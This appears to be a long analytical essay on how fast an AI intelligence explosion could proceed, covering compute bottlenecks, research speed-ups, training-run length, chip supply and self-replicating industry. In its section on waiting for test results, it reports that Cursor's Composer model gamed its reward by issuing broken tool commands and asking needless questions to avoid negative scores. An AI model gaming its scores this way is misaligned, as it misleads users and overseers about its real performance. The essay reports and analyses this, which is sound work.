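Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, from data on AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs will buy more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, and σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee when the relative price of compute falls by 1 per cent.

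They first used compute itself as the input and estimated σ at 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace compute and there is no ceiling. They then used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning its research compute divided by its training compute, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, the ceiling is 1x, so extra researchers add nothing.

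The two estimates disagree because one treats compute as the input to research and the other treats near-frontier experiments as the input, and the prices of the two moved in opposite directions. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This happens when compute can easily replace labor. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies would spend a growing share of their money on experiments whose price was rising only if they had no good substitute.

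The data are too poor to settle which version is right. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The research compute figures are the weakest. According to a press report, OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so their second estimate could be badly wrong. The second regression explains 98 per cent of the variation in the data, but training compute appears on both sides of it, so the close fit is not good evidence that the estimate is right.

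The ratio may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in the same year OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. This ratio of nine to one is 27 times the one-to-three ratio used here, though the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. An error by the same factor every year would not affect σ, but if the ratio changed as the companies grew, both estimates could be wrong.

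Whitfill and Wu got similar results when they varied the years and companies, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, where a ceiling exists. The ceiling would be about 325x with α = 0.5, which is enough for daily doubling, but only about 30x with α at two-thirds, which is far too low. The standard error is 0.10, so 1 is also plausible.

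### Evidence from 2026

Newer work has not resolved the disagreement. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that a software explosion is probably impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that it is unclear whether they must. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model to study when AI labour can replace human labour.

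*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex repeat eight research tasks, three times each, on H100s instead of slower A6000 chips. The results did not consistently improve, and the average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent was limited by its ability to design experiments. One would expect this while AI systems are still weak researchers, since extra chips are of little use for running the wrong experiments. The result is not evidence about a company with excellent AI researchers and too few chips.

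A direct test would vary labour and compute separately. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies could afford to do this at frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising both labour and compute across teams at an AI company. As cheaper alternatives, they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

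The managers' answers would help to estimate α, but they could not show whether there is a ceiling, for the same reason that the factory data cannot. A trial with a hundred times as much labour would be much more informative. With α = 0.5, that increase would raise the pace fourfold if ρ is −0.4, sixfold if ρ is −0.2 and tenfold if ρ is 0. No company can hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents once they are good enough to stand in for researchers.

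### The first speed-up from full automation

The best current estimates of how much full automation would speed up research are based largely on researchers' guesses. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8 times.

Davidson and Houlden draw on a survey of five researchers. When asked directly how much full automation would speed up AI progress, the researchers gave answers ranging from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double this to 10 for software alone, because they attribute half of recent progress to software. Asking instead about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, raised the mean almost threefold, to 14, or 28 for software.

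The other estimates vary even more. *AI 2027* derived a 21-fold speed-up from its interviews about working with a tenth of the compute and a few further assumptions. It also added up specific savings, such as smaller and better-chosen experiments, and forecast a fivefold speed-up from AI that codes better than any human. It forecast a 417-fold speed-up from AI that surpasses the best human researchers, a higher bar than full automation as Davidson and Houlden define it.

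Davidson and Houlden also estimated the speed-up with a Cobb–Douglas model, which has no ceiling. With 30 times as many researchers, software progress is only 2.8 times as fast, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts. If each researcher also thinks 30 times as fast, progress speeds up another 5.5-fold, for a total of about 15. This assumes that compute and labour have equal weight. If compute's weight is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the total is only about 6. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, lower than most of their sources suggest, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives.

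Individual workers report larger gains from AI than research as a whole appears to show. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. In a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a true fourfold gain in labour would only double the pace of research in a Cobb–Douglas model that weights labour and compute equally, or raise it 1.6-fold if compute's weight is two-thirds. That fits Anthropic's judgement that the pace of its progress had not sustainably doubled.

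If research sped up 8 times, the median estimate, the doubling time of software would fall from about 220 days to 27. At 32 times, the top of the range, it would fall to about a week. Daily doubling would require a further speed-up of about 27-fold in the first case and sevenfold in the second, which could come only from later improvements made by the automated researchers. If ρ is −0.2 and the two inputs have equal weight, those improvements would not be enough, because the total speed-up could not exceed 32 times.

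## How long it takes to train and test a new model

Some steps in AI development have to happen in sequence. A lab has to train a model before testing it, and finish the test before learning from the result. The time these steps take, called serial time, would limit the speed of progress even if a lab had unlimited compute and researchers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, which is 90 times the one-day doubling time they consider conceivable. Software could therefore double every day only if most improvements needed no new training run, or if training runs became far shorter.

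### Improvements to a finished model

Davidson and colleagues base their case for daily software doublings on post-training enhancements, some of which developers could build and test within a day. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that selected enhancements improved models by the same amount as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have.

A fivefold gain is 2.3 doublings, and a thirtyfold gain is 4.9. At one doubling a day, even the best of these enhancements would last a lab less than five days. To keep up that pace for a month, the lab would need roughly 6 to 13 of them if their gains multiplied in full. It would probably need more, since the savings from separate improvements to the Transformer overlapped. Epoch AI's estimate also covers known successes, and the one-day figure includes the time to build and test an enhancement but not the time to think of it.

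Davidson and colleagues accept that returns to post-training would eventually diminish, after which the time needed to train new models would limit the speed of progress. They add that AI might find better enhancements and double effective compute in less than a day. Their argument makes a single doubling within a day believable, but gives little reason to expect one every day for weeks.

Post-training has since become very fast. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, said it produces a new version of its model Composer every five hours. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Cursor bases the scores on users' reactions.

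For effective compute to double every day at that rate of release, each version would have to improve on the last as much as if it had been trained with 15 per cent more compute. Cursor measured modest gains. According to daily.dev, a news site for developers, the model's edits survived 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13 per cent and response delays by 10.3 per cent. These figures can't be converted into effective compute, but ten daily doublings would be a jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and users would surely have noticed a bigger improvement than this.

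Larger gains have taken longer. In May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which it called a substantial improvement on Composer 2, released in March. Both start from Kimi K2.5, a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Composer 2.5 rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for a fraction of the price. Post-training can evidently improve a model a lot without a new base model. But even if the improvement was equivalent to 30 times the training compute, that is 4.9 doublings in about two months, or one every 12 days. Cursor also used more compute to train the newer version, so better methods don't explain all of the improvement.

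### Spending efficiency on shorter runs

When post-training no longer improves a model much, a lab has to train a new base model, and if progress were fast it would want to do so quickly. A training run normally uses the methods its developers had when it began, so a long run can finish with outdated ones. Epoch AI has used this, along with trends in hardware and software, to estimate the longest run worth doing.

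Suppose a lab has a fixed set of chips and a deadline, and training methods improve at a steady exponential rate. Starting later gives the lab better methods but less time to train. The run that yields the most effective compute lasts 1.44 times the software doubling time (the doubling time divided by the natural logarithm of 2). If software doubles every 220 days, the best run lasts about ten months. If software doubles every day, the best run lasts 35 hours, so a lab with a deadline in three months should wait until the last day and a half to start.

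With a fixed stock of chips, a lab can shorten a training run by using less compute in it. When a new method doubles training efficiency, the lab can train a better model in the same time or an equally good model in half the time. Davidson and Houlden include this trade-off in a variant of their forecast, where they assume that training has to become twice as fast whenever the pace of software progress doubles. Their rough median guess is that the pace would otherwise double after five doublings of software. In this variant it takes six, because the lab uses one of them to shorten its runs.

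Including retraining hardly changed Davidson and Houlden's results. The chance of three years' progress in one year was 57 per cent with retraining and 56 per cent without it, and the chance of ten years' progress was 19 per cent with it and 17 per cent without. The delay probably raised these chances, rather than lowering them, because their rule also works in reverse. When progress slows, as it always does eventually in their model, training runs can become longer again, which softens the slowdown. Davidson and Houlden also warn against taking more than the first digit of their results seriously, so the differences may mean nothing.

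Their variant is less informative about top speed because it sets no minimum training time. Shortening a run from 90 days to one means halving its length 6.5 times. A lab with fixed chips would have to use a 90-fold gain in training efficiency entirely on shortening the run, and the resulting model would be no better than the one trained for 90 days.

Retraining matters more if automation arrives suddenly. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the same calculation, in which five doublings become six, and concludes that acceleration would take only about 20 per cent longer. That estimate assumes labs have already been shortening their runs. The note also simulates a lab that has just automated its research. The lab's algorithms double in efficiency about once a month, but its latest training run still took 100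 days. It then splits its compute equally between looking for better algorithms and repeatedly retraining its model.

The table gives the time from automation until capabilities become infinite in the simulation. That point is a proxy for whatever limit would really end the explosion.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months if the first run took 30 days | Months if it took 100 days |
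|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times longer. Forethought concludes that if runs still take 100 days when the explosion starts, it is unlikely to take less than ten months, barring extreme assumptions or large gains from post-training and from running models more efficiently. Labs have been making their runs longer, but they have had little reason to hurry, since even a ten-month run can be worthwhile at the recent rate of software progress. A lab that expected automation could plan shorter runs.

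All these calculations assume that a run with half the compute takes half the time. That is true only if the same chips can all work on the smaller run at once. If they cannot, retraining could slow progress much more, according to the note.

### The shortest possible training run

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. Each step needs the parameters from the previous one, so the steps must run one after another. The minimum training time is therefore the number of steps multiplied by the minimum time per step.

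Suppose a lab trains a model on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 4 million. The run takes 500,000 steps, or 11.6 days at two seconds per step. To finish in one day, the lab would have to cut each step to 0.17 seconds. It can shorten the steps by dividing each batch and the model itself among more chips, but this stops helping once the chips spend most of their time waiting for one another.

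Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated the shortest possible time for one training step. In each step, a batch has to pass through the model's layers in order and then back again. Their simplified calculation assumes that each layer requires two matrix multiplications in each direction, so a step takes at least four times the number of layers multiplied by the delay of one multiplication. They measured a minimum delay of about 4.5 microseconds on an A100 chip, however small the matrices were. Messages between chips also take microseconds, so they allowed 9 microseconds for each multiplication and its messages together. With 100 layers, the shortest step is 3.6 milliseconds.

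At that speed, 500,000 steps would take half an hour. Today's runs take far longer than this minimum, since a single multiplication in a large run usually takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. They take months because labs have too few chips for the computation they want to do.

If a training run has to finish within a fixed time, the number of steps is limited, and so is the amount of text the model can train on. Larger models reach this limit sooner because, by the usual rule for dividing compute, the amount of text should grow in proportion to model size. Computation is proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of text, so the largest possible run grows with the square of the time allowed. A run that has to finish in 1/90 of the time can use only about 1/8,100 of the computation.

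The table scales Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's three-month limits for H100 chips down to shorter runs. Beyond the efficient limit, chips spend a growing share of their time waiting for data. Beyond the absolute limit, no number of chips can finish the run in time. The last column shows how much computation a fixed cluster could do in each period if it can do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, about the size of Grok 4's training run.

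| Length of run | Efficient limit (FLOP) | Absolute limit (FLOP) | Output of the fixed cluster (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| One week | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| One day | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁴ |

The cluster could do week-long runs with no loss of efficiency. In a one-day run, its chips would spend some time waiting, but the run would still be far below the absolute limit. These figures are rough, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. In their simulations, connecting all the chips as fast as the eight inside one server raised the efficient limit for three-month runs 20-fold.

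### How large a batch can get

Larger batches mean fewer steps, and therefore a shorter minimum run. A larger batch also gives a less noisy estimate of how to adjust the parameters. While batches are small, doubling their size lets the lab make each adjustment about twice as large, so it needs half as many steps. Above what researchers call the critical batch size, the estimate is already good enough and extra text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

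progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + c/b)

Here b is the batch size and c is the critical batch size. When the two are equal, a step makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times larger raises this to 91 per cent, so the lab processes ten times as much text per step for 1.8 times the progress.

The critical size rises as a model improves, because finding the remaining errors takes more examples. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with roughly the sixth root of training compute, which puts the efficient limit for a three-month run at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If it grew with about the cube root, as the Chinese lab DeepSeek had reported, the limit would be 3 × 10³³ FLOP, but they thought that rather optimistic.

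Two other measurements fall between these assumptions. Schaipp (2026) found in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that the best batch size grows with the amount of training text to the power of 0.57, so ten times as much text requires batches 3.7 times as large and 2.7 times as many steps. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of 0.47 for the critical batch size's exponent. If the amount of text grows with the square root of compute, these estimates imply that batch size grows with compute to the power of 0.28 and 0.24, compared with 0.17 in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline and 0.33 in DeepSeek's results.

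For one-day runs, batch size matters more than its growth rate. By the usual rule, a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 4 trillion tokens. For that many tokens, Schaipp's formula gives a best batch of about 9 million tokens, and the earlier estimate gives a critical batch of about 20 million. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed 4 million. Their limits grow with the square of the batch size, so with these larger batches the efficient limit for a one-day run would be 5 to 25 times higher than in the table. The fixed cluster could then do the run without wasting its chips. But researchers fitted both formulas to much smaller runs, so these batch sizes are long extrapolations.

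Better training methods can reduce the number of steps further. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) started with small batches and enlarged them as the critical size grew. Their billion-parameter model did slightly better than the original run, with 43 per cent fewer steps. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) compared batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens in training on 10.4 billion tokens. The larger batch cut the number of steps from about 40,000 to 5,000 and barely changed the model's final error.

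The delay within each step is harder to reduce. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that it could fall more than tenfold with anything like present technology. Using models with fewer, wider layers would also shorten each step, but the two researchers found little research on how much worse such models would perform. Even without these improvements, a one-day training run looks technically feasible. The main drawback for a lab with a fixed number of chips is that a one-day run gets only a ninetieth of the compute of a three-month run.

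### Learning from tasks that take hours

A training step can take milliseconds when a model learns to predict text, because the correct next word is already in the data. In reinforcement learning, the model usually has to finish a task before it gets a score. If the task takes eight hours, a lab can run thousands of attempts at once but complete only three rounds of attempts and updates a day. Two hundred rounds would take 67 days, and more chips would reduce that time only if they made each attempt faster.

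How much of the eight hours a lab could eliminate depends on how that time is spent. AI that thinks at 30 times human speed, as in Davidson and Houlden's definition of full automation, would do eight hours of human thinking in 16 minutes. It would still have to wait for programs to run, experiments to finish and people to reply. The waiting is a particular problem for a software explosion, because the skill that most needs to improve is AI research, and many research tasks involve training a model and testing it.

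A lab could score partial progress, but the model might then learn to produce promising beginnings rather than good final results. The lab could also simulate the slow parts of a task. Cursor already simulates the computers Composer works on, but its engineers find users much harder to simulate. Errors in a simulated user would distort what the model learns, so Cursor trains on real users and has to wait for them to respond.

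Cursor's five-hour cycle works because most of the feedback arrives quickly. daily.dev lists longer tasks among the company's plans. The result of an eight-hour task would arrive after Cursor had produced at least one newer version of the model. Cursor could still learn from it, but it might reveal mistakes that the current version no longer makes. The faster a lab updates its models, the more outdated its feedback from long tasks becomes.

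### Waiting for test results

Testing takes serial time for the same reason. A lab can run all its tests at once but has to wait for the slowest one to finish. If a new model is better than the last one mainly at projects that take two days, fully testing that improvement also takes two days. Faster models would shorten the test only as much as they shortened the projects. A lab could use shorter tests, but it would have to trust that they predict performance on long projects, much as it has to trust that small experiments predict large training runs.

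Automatic scores can also be wrong in ways that training makes worse. According to daily.dev, Cursor's Composer model learned to issue broken commands to its tools because this avoided negative scores, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Both habits protected its score, so someone had to examine the model's behavior to find them. A lab that produced a much better model every day would have to do that within hours, not counting time for safety reviews.

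A lab could avoid the wait by starting on the next model while it was still testing the last one. Progress could then be faster than testing, but the lab would be using models it hadn't finished checking to build their successors. If effective compute doubled every day and a flaw took three days to find, the flawed model would by then have helped to build one with eight times its effective compute.

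## How fast chips, power and factories could multiply

A lab with a fixed cluster has to divide its chips between training runs, experiments and AI researchers. More chips would allow more of all three, and software would no longer have to supply all of a daily doubling in effective training compute. But the stock of chips takes months to double. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, doubling every seven and a half months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips.

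According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at the same rate and double about every 275 days. For chips alone to double effective compute every day, their growth would have to speed up about 275-fold, compared with 200-fold for software.

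Some of this growth comes from making more chips and some from making better ones. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Epoch AI found that the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, because a larger share of them were powerful models. The increase in the number of chips accounted for about 70 per cent of that doubling, and the improvement in their quality for about 30 per cent.

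Chipmakers already cannot meet demand. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the company's advanced capacity was about three times short of what its major customers planned to use (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand*). Tripling that capacity would be only about 1.6 doublings. TSMC has since said that it is doubling the pace at which it adds advanced capacity (TechNode, *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges*, 2026). It plans to start mass production of its newest generation of chips at five facilities within a year, although Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* calls even three at once highly uncommon.

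The scarcest input also keeps changing. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes shortages of data-centre power and of packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, followed by a shortage of factories for both advanced processors and memory. TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* reports that packaging is again scarcer than processors, and that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects shortages until 2027 or later. The stock of usable chips can't double unless the supply of each of these inputs doubles or each chip needs less of them.

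### Delays that a better design avoids

An advanced chip takes about 90 days to manufacture, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving on how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Most factories take one to two years to build, and the fastest large ones take about six months (Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days), but a new chip factory takes years. Data centres can expand faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025.

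Existing factories can start making a better chip design within weeks, which avoids the wait for a new factory. But a better design doesn't shorten the 90 days it takes to make a chip, or improve the chips already in data centres. Suppose factories produce a sixth of the existing stock's computing power every month, the average rate behind a tripling in one year. The stock then doubles in six months. Now suppose AI designs a chip ten times as good, and the factories switch to it at once. They still deliver the old chips for three months, and the stock grows by half. The new chips supply the other half in nine days, so the doubling time falls only from six months to a little over three.

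A fixed delay in the factory doesn't limit how fast chip output can grow. If manufacturers could double the number of chips they start each week, the number they finish each week would double three months later. But the delay does slow the chip technology loop, because AI can't use better chips to design the next ones until the factory has finished them.

Other improvements take longer than a new design. Davidson and colleagues point out that when ASML improves its lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, the new machines have to be built and installed in factories before they can be used. Basic research on materials can take even longer. But they think the slowest parts contribute little of the progress, so the loop as a whole need not be that slow.

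### Factories that build factories

More chip factories need more machine tools, steel, concrete and power, and each of those needs factories of its own. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is named for a feedback loop in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. The paper predicts that this loop will start only after AI has automated thinking work.

Before machines replace human workers, AI could direct those workers through phones and sensors. Forethought guesses that this would raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. This would be a one-time gain of just over three doublings. Growth could continue only once machines replaced the workers, because the number of workers would otherwise limit output.

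The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Forethought makes two rough estimates of how fast automated industry could copy itself with today's technology.

The estimate Forethought trusts more compares the value that American factories add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. It cites US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures of $2.6 trillion for the value added in 2022 and $5.4 trillion for the capital, so the capital would take 5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years to produce its own value. (Forethought prints both figures as billions, but they must be trillions, since manufacturing makes up about a tenth of a US economy of more than $25 trillion. The ratio is the same either way.) If factories reinvested their output continuously, growth would compound and capital would double in 1.4 years.

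Forethought then adjusts the two-year estimate. The extra cost of building factories quickly and the wages left out of the calculation would lengthen it, but automated factories could shorten it by running day and night. Forethought also thinks superhuman AI running the equipment might cut the time by a factor of two to four, which leaves a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

This method counts a dollar of breakfast cereal the same as a dollar of machine tools. It also leaves out the mines, power stations and construction firms that new factories depend on.

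The other estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive as the average person would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

A doubling time of five months is too optimistic, because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Manufacturers may spread that cost over ten years. If the stock of factories has to double every year, each factory has to repay its cost in one year, which makes that part of the robot's price ten times higher. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. It then roughly halves that figure, because human thinking might account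 for half the cost of a robot and AI could do that thinking.

The payback time depends heavily on the robot's price. Binder assumes $30,000, which gives a payback time of six weeks, although the robots would still need the same factories. In its main text, Forethought estimates that the first doubling would take "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends with "a few years".

### Counting every supplier

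*The AI Industrial Explosion* deals with both faults of the value-added method. It uses American input–output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from all the others, together with data on each industry's equipment. If nobody consumes anything, each industry's output goes to three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. Ax is the part that industries use up as materials, Dx is the part that replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the part that adds new equipment, where g is the growth rate and B is the equipment needed per dollar of yearly output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest g at which some mix of industries can satisfy an equation like this.

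With only one industry, the equation reduces to g = (1 − A − D) ÷ B. Suppose a dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials and needs 80 cents' worth of equipment, of which 8 cents' worth wears out each year. The remaining 52 cents buys new equipment, so g is 0.52 ÷ 0.80 = 0.65 a year and the economy doubles in 13 months.

The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times. Each row includes one more cost than the row above it. The middle column assumes that machines run around the clock except for realistic maintenance stops, and the last column assumes that they never stop.

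| What the calculation includes | Months to double, with maintenance | Months to double, with no stops |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 11 | 7 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 12 | 7 |
| Time to build and deliver equipment | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 26 | 15 |

Even if robots and the computers that control them cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row rises only from 11 months to 18. A few jobs that robots can't do wouldn't matter at first either. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone could move to that task.

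These speeds apply to an economy that already produces the fastest-growing mix of goods. Machinery would be 17 per cent of output in that mix, but it is 1.1 per cent of American output today. As *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts it, today's economy makes too little of "the stuff that makes stuff". Binder estimates that once AI can do all human work, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Industry would therefore need several years of rebuilding to reach his annual doubling.

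The most important objection for AI progress came from a commenter on the first post in the series, who thought the most advanced chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chip-making uses a small part of the economy's capital and that extra factories can make up for long lead times. The commenter still doubted that spending could scale up such a complex industry so quickly. Another reply was that the lithography machines for the most advanced chips may be hard to multiply, but that production of older kinds of chips should be easier to expand.

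Binder's answer works better for the economy than for AI. An economy can double while advanced chips lag behind, as long as it has enough chips to control its robots. Extra steel doesn't increase effective compute. AI might run on older kinds of chips, but they would need more power for the same computation, and power is one of the slower things to expand.

### Cheaper machines and shorter delays

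In the third post of his series, Binder asks how much faster an automated economy could grow if it dropped the methods American industry uses, which suit expensive workers and low interest rates. It could do without offices and driver's cabs. It could run every plant as well as the best ones, and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years adds little when the economy doubles every year. It could also go back to methods that need more labour and less equipment. A steel mill from 1947 needs more workers than a modern one but less capital for each ton of steel. Together, these changes would bring the doubling time down to between four and eight months.

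Binder doubts that existing or past methods could go much faster, partly because delays matter more as growth speeds up. If new equipment starts working only after a delay, the growth rate g satisfies

g = k × e^(−gτ)

where τ is the delay and k is the growth rate without any delay. When the delay is much shorter than the doubling time, g is close to k. When it is longer, even a large rise in k barely raises g.

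The formula shows what it would take for factories to double every day. The table shows how quickly equipment would have to produce output worth as much as itself.

| Doubling time | With a delay of 1 day | With a delay of 7 days | With a delay of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 17 hours | 16 minutes | 0.12 milliseconds |
| 7 days | 9 days | 5 days | 12 hours |
| 30 days | 42 days | 37 days | 22 days |

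Binder thinks robot crews might finish large factories in three to six months. Because builders use materials gradually, the average delay between using them and finishing the factory would be about half that. Even a 30-day delay would rule out daily doubling, however productive the factories were, though monthly doubling would still be conceivable.

One way to cut delays is to make everything smaller. A commenter on the third post had designed a self-copying machine shop on paper and found that most industrial processes run N times faster when they are N times smaller. He estimated that a shop a fifth of normal size would have a doubling time of about five weeks. It would spend most of its time copying itself and later build full-sized goods. Some processes, such as those that depend on ovens or electric motors, don't speed up this way, and the estimate is one engineer's rough calculation.

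### How much practice could speed things up

Products usually get cheaper to make as an industry produces more of them. Economists describe this with a learning curve, which shows how many times production must double before the cost halves. If robots and the factories that make them cost half as much to build, the same output can pay for twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

Forethought collected estimates of how many times production must double for costs to halve. The estimate is about three for the American economy as a whole, one to 2.5 for hardware industries, and two to ten for energy. The only estimate for robots, from the investment firm ARK Invest, is one, but ARK did not provide its data. Forethought settles on a range of one to five.

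Suppose that industry starts out doubling once a year and that its doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. After about 25 doublings and just under six years, industry would be doubling every day.

Whether there is room for 25 doublings depends on what is growing. Forethought starts with the roughly 100,000 humanoid robots that companies had built by 2025 and estimates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power a billion times as many. That is 30 doublings, enough to reach daily doubling if costs halve every three doublings but not if they halve every four. In Forethought's most optimistic case, costs halve with every doubling and the number of robots ends up doubling in less than a second, a sign that the curve has been extended far beyond the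 range where it is meaningful.

Starting with humanoid robots is also generous, because few have been built yet. The power stations, mines and steelworks that robots need have much less room to grow. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and Binder estimates that solar panels covering all land would produce about 6,000. That is a 333-fold increase, or 8.4 doublings. If costs in the energy industry halve every two to ten doublings, as Forethought's sources suggest, a doubling time of one year would fall only to between three weeks and seven months. Forethought acknowledges that one kind of equipment with a worse learning curve could hold back the rest.

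### The energy needed to build a power supply

Learning curves are extrapolations, so in the fourth post of the series Binder looks for a physical limit instead. The post uses energy payback time, the time a power system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If every part of the economy needs energy, this time limits how fast the economy can keep growing. Binder estimates that with today's solar farms, the payback time for the whole electricity industry would be 1.6 years.

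Materials limit how fast a power system can multiply. No technology can turn ore into metal with less than a certain amount of energy, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. To multiply faster, a power system therefore has to use much less material. Binder designed one on paper that has to last only a year. Its solar panels are thin plastic films that robots unroll on the ground and staple down. Its batteries are made from iron ore, and aluminium cables carry the power.

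For a version with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of cable, producing the materials takes 0.90 megajoules for each watt of average output. One watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the energy payback time is 0.90 ÷ 0.0864 = 10.4 days. With continuous reinvestment, that would allow a doubling every seven days. Including the energy needed to build the factories that make the panels and cables raises the minimum doubling time to 13 days, and delays in processing materials and building factories raise it to 16.

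| Design | Payback in days, with today's processes | Payback in days, at the physical minimum | Shortest doubling time in days, with today's processes, factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no batteries | 1.7 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Power used on site, batteries | 4.3 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 km of cable, no batteries | 12.3 | 4.3 | 23 |
| 1,000 km of cable, batteries | 10.4 | 3.4 | 16 |

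The times in the first two columns are much shorter than those in the last because they leave out factories. Panels can't make more panels without factories, and once Binder counts those, no design doubles in less than nine days. The shorter times fit the view of a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion*, who cited duckweed, a fast-growing water plant, to argue that nothing in physics forces solar panels to take a year, rather than a day or two, to generate the energy used to make them.

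Several assumptions make these limits optimistic. Nobody yet manufactures the solar cells at scale, and laboratories have tested the batteries' catalyst for only hundreds of hours. Binder sized the factories with the help of an AI model, Claude. He also expects that long supply chains could make robots and chips multiply more slowly than power. However, computing power can grow faster than the electricity supply if each new generation of chips uses less energy for the same work.

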